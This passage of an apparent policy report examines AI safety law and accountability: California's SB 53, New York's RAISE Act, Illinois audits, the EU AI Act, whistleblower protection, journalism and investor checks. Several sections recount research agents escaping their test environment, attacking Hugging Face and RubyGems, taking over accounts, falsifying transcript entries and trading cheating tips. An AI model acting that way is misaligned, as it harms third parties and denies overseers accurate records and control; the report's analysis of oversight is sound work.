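| Testing by the state | US early-access framework; EU AI Act | A planned release; in the EU, doubts about compliance or serious risk | None under the US framework; in the EU, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Government testers or experts they appoint |
| Delay or withdrawal | US export controls; EU AI Act | The government's own judgment | Export-control penalties; the EU fine | The Commerce Department; the European Commission |

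### SB 53 and the ban on false safety statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models in-house. Because each company chooses its own thresholds, a company with a lax framework can still comply fully with the law.

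With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they cut and why. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can compare it with the published version during that time.

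The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Suppose a large developer says it monitors every agent working in-house, but its monitors were never switched on for one set of tests. California would have to show that the statement was materially misleading. The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, such as a log that later proved incomplete. The FTC's substantiation rule is stricter because a company must have evidence for a claim before making it.

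SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised crimes by a model or a model escaping control. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. SB 53 would not cover a false statement about those harms.

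Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Among other changes, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

### Would the Hugging Face attack count as an incident?

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A break-in that kills or injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage counts as a critical safety incident only if the model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk and have happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

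The July attack on Hugging Face is a hard case under that definition. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the agents' transcripts, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not falsification. California could argue that the falsification qualifies. OpenAI could reply that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. The public can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report, because these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

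In August OpenAI asked for a broader rule. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description almost exactly. In 2024 OpenAI had opposed California's attempt to regulate frontier AI.

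New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and model reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law and can write further rules. The office may matter more than the fines, since California has no comparable body for frontier AI. Developers must also file disclosure statements and pay a levy, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

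The biggest practical difference between New York's and California's rules is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. Illinois also chose 72 hours, counted from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that had been a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, at the start of the roughly five days in which agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, after the attack was over. A fast report would not have stopped the attack by itself, but somebody outside the company could have asked why the tests were resuming.

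### Did OpenAI break SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as its first at the High level for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will not release a High model without safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

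The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that some of those safeguards were missing. It saw no sign of the protection the framework requires against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk comes together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

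SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so one thing to check is what the framework required on release day. Anyone can read the text, but reasonable readers disagreed about it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. OpenAI published its explanation in the report released with the model, which makes it weaker evidence than if it had appeared a month earlier. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the launch.

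The other question is whether the model really lacked long-range autonomy. Outsiders could see that OpenAI relied on substitute tests because it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, and that its previous model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. They couldn't see how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had weighed that evidence. An auditor would ask for the group's dated notes. OpenAI's reading would look sincere if the notes discussed autonomy as a condition before the launch, but like an excuse if the condition first appeared after somebody noticed the missing safeguards.

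The good-faith exception in SB 53 covers false statements but not the duty to comply with a company's own framework. OpenAI could therefore show good faith to escape a charge of misleading the public and still face one of breaking its own rule. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but nothing in the law lets a later change excuse an earlier breach.

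Punishing OpenAI here would give other companies a reason to rate their models lower. OpenAI rated the model High without being sure, as a cautious developer should, and that rating created the duty the company allegedly broke. A regulator could avoid discouraging cautious ratings by counting the rating in the company's favour when setting the penalty, which SB 53 links to the severity of the violation.

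In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. This is normal for prosecutors, but it meant customers and rivals could not tell whether the state had cleared OpenAI, was still investigating or had never opened an investigation.

### Why older laws did the work

California acted publicly over Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued about seven weeks later. The complaint says OpenAI had answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, as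 quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

The suit makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and includes the charge that OpenAI misled people about its testing. The second is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Here the state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK. To prove public nuisance, the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a promise or that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident.

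Consumer laws carry smaller fines than SB 53, at $2,500 per violation, but they let a court order a company to change its practices and give up profits. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, and its duties apply on top of those in other laws. Anyone checking whether a developer's safety claims have legal consequences should therefore read consumer law as well as the AI statutes.

Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the FTC is also investigating the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Iowa's attorney general leads a 15-state group seeking information about the attack. Several investigators may get more from the company than one would, but they could also all receive the same few dozen redacted messages.

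### Illinois audits and California's licences

Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act's list of definitions doesn't include "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepted from OpenAI, counts as one.

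The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents that the company published in redacted form. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe material deviations, assess internal controls and explain the method. A named lead auditor must sign it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

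Suppose a company's framework promises a safety review before each release, and the company makes eight releases in a year. The auditor finds seven complete reviews and one that staff finished four days after launch. If the late review is a material deviation, the act requires the report to describe it and give the company's reason. The auditor decides whether one late review in eight still amounts to substantial compliance. The audit doesn't show that the models are safe, because the auditor compares the company with its own framework. An annual report could also describe models that customers no longer use. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days apart.

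The act gives the state's attorney general and emergency agency access to the report on request, but with redactions. An official who doubts a redaction would probably need a subpoena to read the removed text.

According to Latham & Watkins (2026), Illinois penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that members of the public cannot sue under these laws in any of the three states. The delay to 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half from the signing to build the skills they will need under the law.

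California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets a state agency designate evaluators that have shown expertise, independence and documented methods (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 813 does not require developers to commission an evaluation, whereas Illinois will require audits but will have no state list of approved auditors. A developer could satisfy both states by hiring a California-designated evaluator for its Illinois audit.

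### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more models than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

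The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the detail. Developers that sign it submit a safety framework and a report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when they can't find qualified ones. A first incident report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

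The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. No American state law in the table gives officials the power to test models. The weakness of the EU system is that most of the evidence goes to the Commission and much less is made public. The EU duties also centre on models that companies place on the EU market, so they don't clearly cover a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

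### Early access in Washington

Federal officials see models before release under an arrangement that is formally voluntary. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Thirty days include about 21 working days, just enough for the 20 that AEF-1 treats as a common minimum for an independent test. But 30 days is the maximum, so a company could offer as few as five.

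On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare regards the result as licensing in practice. Companies will be more reluctant to refuse voluntary requests now that the government has shown it can take a model off the market.

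A formal licensing system would normally have published criteria, a deadline and an appeals process, so outsiders could judge whether officials had applied the rules fairly. An informal system gives outsiders no such standard, but it might catch a dangerous model faster because officials don't have to write rules first.

The results are secret too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that, as of early November, the administration would not release information about the framework. Some secrecy is justified, because a test report could describe how to misuse a model. But that doesn't justify withholding the name of the model version, the dates of access or whether officials asked for changes. Without those facts, a buyer can learn almost nothing from a developer's statement that the government has tested its model,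 since the tests could have lasted a month and found no problems, or lasted two days and led to objections that the company rejected. Buyers can at least ask the developer for these facts and note any refusal.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Under the White House accord of 29 September, each company selects the people in all four layers of control: the staff who run the controls, the internal team that checks them, the outside auditor and the board committee. The accord has no penalties, and its only deadline is for hiring auditors by the end of the year.

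Existing laws could still give the accord some force. If a frontier developer announces that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls over catastrophic risk when none has, California could treat the announcement as a false statement under SB 53. A signatory that says nothing about its progress avoids this risk. Readers can therefore look for public statements from each company that give the auditor's name, the date of appointment and the scope of the work, because a vague promise is very hard to enforce.

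Congress has moved quickly but has not passed anything. Kalkar and colleagues describe two earlier texts. A June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have had the Commerce Department's testing centre lead the licensing of private bodies to assess frontier models. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would have required large developers to be assessed by a licensed body every six months.

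Three major proposals existed by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer must do before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would turn June's informal practice into law.

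The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face without any argument over definitions. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, six months after the first Illinois audits are due. For at least the next year, state laws will probably matter more to anyone checking a developer's claims.

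### Self-policing or mandates

The best evidence for self-policing is how much companies have handed over voluntarily. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts and access to nine researchers within three weeks of agreeing to an investigation. California used a subpoena and got a few dozen redacted messages in seven weeks. A company that invites a reviewer has less reason to guard its evidence than one that expects a lawsuit. Voluntary rules are also easier to improve, which was Karnofsky's argument for tolerating rough early frameworks.

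Laws that punish broken promises can also lead companies to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer that commits to specific safeguards has many more ways to break the law than one that commits only to "appropriate safeguards". Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification but warn that a mandate without sound institutions can leave the industry in control of its own oversight. They also object that current laws focus on catastrophic risk and on the model itself. The same model might draft emails for one company and screen job applicants for another, and only the second use may need an outside check.

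But the agreed terms excluded most of the conduct that California is now suing over. Voluntary access also lets a company with something to hide decline, and outsiders can't tell its silence from DeepSeek's. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers it unreasonable for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). His earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, included outside audits, and he expects them to return under California's next governor.

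Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as a low floor because it only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. The law also adds little cost, despite complaints, because OpenAI, Anthropic and others published frameworks before it required them. Their extra burden is mostly that somebody can now hold them to what they wrote.

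Mandates look strongest when they make a company keep evidence and show it to someone else, because this needs no agreement about how dangerous a model is. The case for officials setting danger thresholds themselves is weaker, since the tests behind those thresholds change with almost every release. Companies still have an incentive to promise less, which a legislature could reduce by requiring each framework to name its tests, its thresholds and the person who can stop a launch. A company could still choose a weak threshold, but it would have to state that threshold instead of just calling it "appropriate".

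## How journalists and insiders test the official account

While California's subpoena produced only a few dozen redacted messages from OpenAI, insiders showed reporters at The New York Times internal emails in which OpenAI staff had warned executives about how the company tested its models. Reporting can therefore uncover evidence that no official has thought to ask for, but only when someone is willing to take a risk, and that person often has a stake in the story.

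### A reporter's procedure

Suppose a software company announces that its AI assistant "resolves 90% of customer calls", and several news sites repeat the figure. A reporter could check the claim in seven steps.

1. Trace the claim to its first document. The news stories may all rely on a press release, which took the figure from a slide for investors. The slide may include a condition that later versions dropped, such as "in a pilot with one retailer".
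2. Ask for the denominator and the conditions. If the retailer received 10,000 calls, passed 4,000 simple ones to the assistant and counted 3,600 as resolved, the assistant resolved 90% of its own calls but 36% of all calls. The reporter should also ask what "resolved" means, because a caller who gives up and hangs up can look like a success.
3. Try the product. If the claim is true, 30 test calls of the kind the pilot covered should produce about 27 successes, and rarely fewer than 23. Thirty calls can't confirm the 90%, but 18 successes would be good evidence against it.
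4. Find experts without a stake. A rival's engineer and a consultant who installs the product both know the subject, and both gain from one answer. If nobody well informed is neutral, the reporter can quote people with opposing interests and state what those interests are.
5. Compare versions over time. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, did this with California's SB 53. It found that between 2 and 5 September 2025 legislators had replaced dozens of lines in a way that narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. It then requested records that might reveal who had asked for the changes, and got only letters to committees. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details.
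6. Look for people and papers inside. A former employee may remember how the company arrived at 90%, but a dated email is better evidence, especially if a second person confirms it. The reporter should agree with the source beforehand what can appear in print, since the wording of a document can reveal who leaked it.
7. Give the company a chance to answer. This works best if the reporter sends each specific statement and a deadline. The company may show that the reporter is wrong. If it replies only that it takes quality seriously, readers can see that it hasn't disputed the facts.

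### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

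OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it, and added "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Piper's second story, on 22 May, compared that denial with leaked company documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* summarises the finding that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Piper also reported that some people had only seven days to sign their exit papers.

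The documents didn't contradict Altman's statement that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, but a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. His claim that he didn't know about the clause is harder to defend, because his signature was on the papers. Executives sometimes sign things they haven't read, so an email in which he discussed the clause would have been stronger evidence.

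OpenAI changed its policy on 23 May, six days after the first story. NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* quotes a memo telling former staff that the company would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. OpenAI also apologised and dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release did not cover people whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

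Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its competitor Anthropic, stated in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had lied directly to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement. Altman's signature is better evidence than the declaration, because its value doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### What OpenAI left out about its runaway agents

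OpenAI's report of 26 August 2026 was its fullest account of the attack on Hugging Face. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI wrote that its models had reached the open internet by 26 May, and that an internal team noticed. The outside investigation could not cover the earlier months because its terms limited it to the week of the attack. Researchers and reporters then found several things the public account had left out.

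On 11 September, researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had begun attacking RubyGems, a code-sharing service for programmers, on 11 May. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the agents opened a new account every two or three minutes and uploaded hundreds of files. RubyGems had to close registration for four days. OpenAI confirmed the incident and said its agents had used the site "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information".

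OpenAI's reply describes the agents' tasks accurately but is misleading about their conduct. The files held copies of web pages, including calendars from a British government site, which fits OpenAI's explanation that it had told the agents to fill in spreadsheets and write reports. But the agents also tried to steal users' login details through a previously unknown flaw, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. Nobody has established whether they succeeded.

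A later Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack*, gave an earlier start date for the attack on Hugging Face itself. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that the agents had taken over two user accounts there and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. In August it had disclosed the theft of one user's credential, but researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go further. Reuters also reported that the researchers stressed they had no evidence of a successful break-in in May.

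Reuters asked two other specialists to look at the evidence: Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne, and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, the AI safety group that had found the RubyGems attack. Both attributed the activity to OpenAI's agents. Neither was a complete outsider, but their agreement is still useful because other researchers could examine the same traces.

Reporting also helped separate what OpenAI had concealed from what it had missed. Bueno Rebolledo and colleagues write that OpenAI kept quiet about an incident in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating. In the RubyGems case, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' role only after the Nightingale Collective found it. A subpoena could have uncovered the wiki incident, but it would have been much less useful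 in the RubyGems case because OpenAI did not know its agents were involved.

A New York Times story, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reports that months before the attack, two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on time.

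The emails are strong evidence of the warning and the reply. The claim that no new security measures followed has weaker support because it comes from unnamed workers. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The Times looked for a pattern by asking outside security researchers how OpenAI had treated their warnings. One firm, Hacktron, had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's security chief called it "pretty sad" that Hacktron had gone to such lengths but later apologised, and the company paid the firm $6,500.

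Better monitoring might have made a difference. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, according to a late October statement from OpenAI, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the attack. Engineers who build monitors after an attack know what to look for, so the 30 hours may overstate how well these monitors would have done in July.

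The Times story, which was based on a leak, also let members of Congress check an answer they had already received. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated 31 August, had left out the employees' warnings.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, reports both sides. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company fired her for accessing an executive's email, which she could open because of earlier work. OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive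 information more than once, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. Disappearing messages are consistent with either account, since people use them both to hide leaks and to keep ordinary conversations private. A reporter would learn more by asking OpenAI for the dated policy and the specific breach, and by asking whether other employees who did the same thing kept their jobs.

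Even if OpenAI is right about all three, the case may discourage others. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Reporters and evaluators depend on those colleagues.

### What protects an insider

| Route | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
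| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, for dangers | Staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The attorney general, a federal authority, managers |
| California labour law, for breaches | All employees | A suspected breach of any law, including SB 53 | Public authorities, managers |
| EU reporting tool | People with a professional connection to the company | A suspected breach of the AI Act | The EU's AI Office |
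| Proposed federal act | Employees and contractors, current and former | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, serious dangers that the company mishandles | Congress, the Justice Department, managers |

The labour code, as FindLaw reproduces it, preserves the right of employees outside safety roles to report breaches of SB 53. This supports the broader reading in LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, over the Public Press's description of the law as covering only employees in safety roles. An engineer outside the safety team who knows that a published safety statement is false can therefore take the evidence to the attorney general. But only safety staff can report a danger that breaks no law, and only if it meets SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

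Employees who sue over a dismissal must show that a protected report probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The three OpenAI researchers might struggle to use this rule, because the law does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR. But the researchers wrote that they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives. If they had told those executives about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, the burden of proof could shift to OpenAI.

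SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors each quarter. If the two employees in the Times story had used such a channel, and their warning had met the law's threshold, the directors should have seen it within about three months.

The biggest gap in whistleblower protection is for contractors, who often do safety testing. LawAI notes that California's labour law leaves them out, while New York's covers them and also protects reports of a danger to the public that breaks no law. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53, though an employee can also sue for damages. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that AI companies feared wider protections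 would be used unfairly and would expose trade secrets. That is a fair objection to protecting public leaks, but a weaker one to protecting a contractor who writes confidentially to the attorney general.

Europe's tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the deadlines as seven working days to confirm receipt, 14 to decide whether the AI Office can handle the case and normally three months to report on follow-up. An employee who reported OpenAI's first security alert on 27 June, the day it came, could have waited until 7 July for confirmation and until 16 July for a decision on whether the AI Office could handle the case, by which time the attack was over. The EU's legal protection against retaliation has applied automatically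 to AI Act reports only since 2 August 2026, and it would probably do little for an employee dismissed in San Francisco.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists its remedies as reinstatement and double back pay. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill offers no reward, unlike the SEC's programme for reports of securities fraud. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal because it covers any "substantial and specific" danger. They conclude that if an employee had warned the government that OpenAI's test environment might fail, that person's protection under present law would have been unclear.

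None of the American routes in the table covers disclosures to journalists, so a source who shows an email to a reporter in California relies mainly on the reporter's discretion. The EU's Whistleblower Directive can protect someone who goes public, but generally only after official channels have failed to act or when the danger is imminent.

### What studies of AI coverage have found

Most AI stories involve no leaks. In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to its *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost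 twice the share from universities.

These figures show who sets the agenda, but not whether the reporters were too trusting. Even a hostile review of a new chatbot would count towards the 60%. The study also predates ChatGPT by four years.

Studies of tone in leading newspapers are more reassuring. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on an analysis of The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, which found their coverage more critical than researchers had assumed. *Disappointment or hype*, a content analysis of three American dailies, also found a generally cautious tone, though coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. That finding supports the fourth step of the procedure.

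Elite newspapers can afford specialist reporters, so these results may not hold for trade publications or small newsrooms. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) advised reporters to use more kinds of source, investigate AI promises in practice, and give more space to companies that don't use AI or have trouble with it. The institute published its search string, codebook and full dataset, so others can repeat the analysis.

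Readers can do a small check of an outlet's AI coverage by counting how many stories began with a company announcement and how many of those quote somebody without a stake. If 12 of the last 20 stories began with an announcement and three of those 12 quote such a person, the other nine gave readers no independent view of the company's claims, whatever their tone.

### The press's own interests

AI companies often give reporters a new model before launch, on condition that they publish nothing until an agreed hour. This embargo gives reporters time to test the model. Without it, the outlet that checked least would publish first. But reporters who want early access to the next model have a reason to go easy on the company, as METR does with developers. An embargo that also forbids reporters to consult outsiders leaves only the company's experts in the story. Outlets can reduce both problems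 by telling readers the embargo's terms and testing the model again after launch.

Some publishers also earn money from AI companies. Vox Media, which owns Vox, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, a week after Piper's second story. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, had announced one on 22 May. Vox discloses the deal in its AI articles and states that its reporting remains editorially independent. The Journal's RubyGems story is better evidence of independence than that statement, because it was unwelcome news for a paying partner. Readers still can't see any stories that editors decided not to pursue.

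Lawsuits give some publications an incentive to cover AI companies critically. The New York Times and the parent organisation of Mother Jones have both sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. OpenAI denies the claims in both suits, and Microsoft denies the Times' claims. Both publications disclose their suits in their coverage of the Hugging Face attack. The Times' suit gives readers a reason to discount its choice of adjectives, but it doesn't make the emails less genuine, and OpenAI's published reply did not dispute that they existed.

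Charities also pay for some AI reporting. The Public Press disclosed that a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported its investigation of SB 53. Disclosure is only a partial safeguard, because a funder can influence which subjects get attention without editing the reporting. In this case readers have a better safeguard, because the successive drafts of the bill are public and anyone can compare them.

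## How investors and insurers check AI claims

When a company doesn't answer questions about its AI, a reporter can publish that fact, but an investor can withhold money until the company answers and insist on checking the answer. Technical due diligence, the examination of a company's technology before a deal, should therefore catch most false AI claims. However, one investor in the shopping app Nate asked the right question in writing and invested despite receiving a poor answer.

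### Five checks before paying

Suppose a start-up wants $5 million and says its software answers 95% of its clients' customer emails without human help.

1. Test the live product without warning. Use accounts and payment cards that the company can't link to the investor, and send many requests at once. Software can answer 50 emails about as fast as one, while 20 people who need four minutes each would take 12 minutes to clear them.
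2. Ask for the log of every time a person stepped in, and draw the sample from the raw records instead of a summary. If the claim is true, 100 random emails should include about five with human help, and rarely more than ten.
3. Set the computing bills against the claimed usage. Two million emails a month, at 3,000 tokens each (the word fragments by which AI suppliers charge), come to six billion tokens. At $1 per million, the bill should be about $6,000, and a bill of $300 would suggest that the model handles a twentieth of the mail. The invoices also show whose model it is, which matters if the company calls its AI proprietary. Payroll belongs in the same check, because hidden workers still have to be paid.
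4. Call customers that the investor has picked from the full list. Ask what the software did for them last week, since people are often polite about products they barely use.
5. Write the claim into the contract as a warranty, a promise that a stated fact is true on the day of signing. It should name the measure, the period and what counts as human help. An investor can then claim for breach without proving that the founder meant to deceive.

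A warranty is worth little if the company has already spent the investment when its claim proves false. To reduce this risk, investors can pay in instalments and ask founders who sell their own shares to sign the warranty personally. A company may refuse to show raw logs because they contain customers' data, but it can let the investor's technical adviser read redacted logs on its premises. If it refuses that too, the investor should assume the 95% figure is a guess.

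### Nate's two funding rounds

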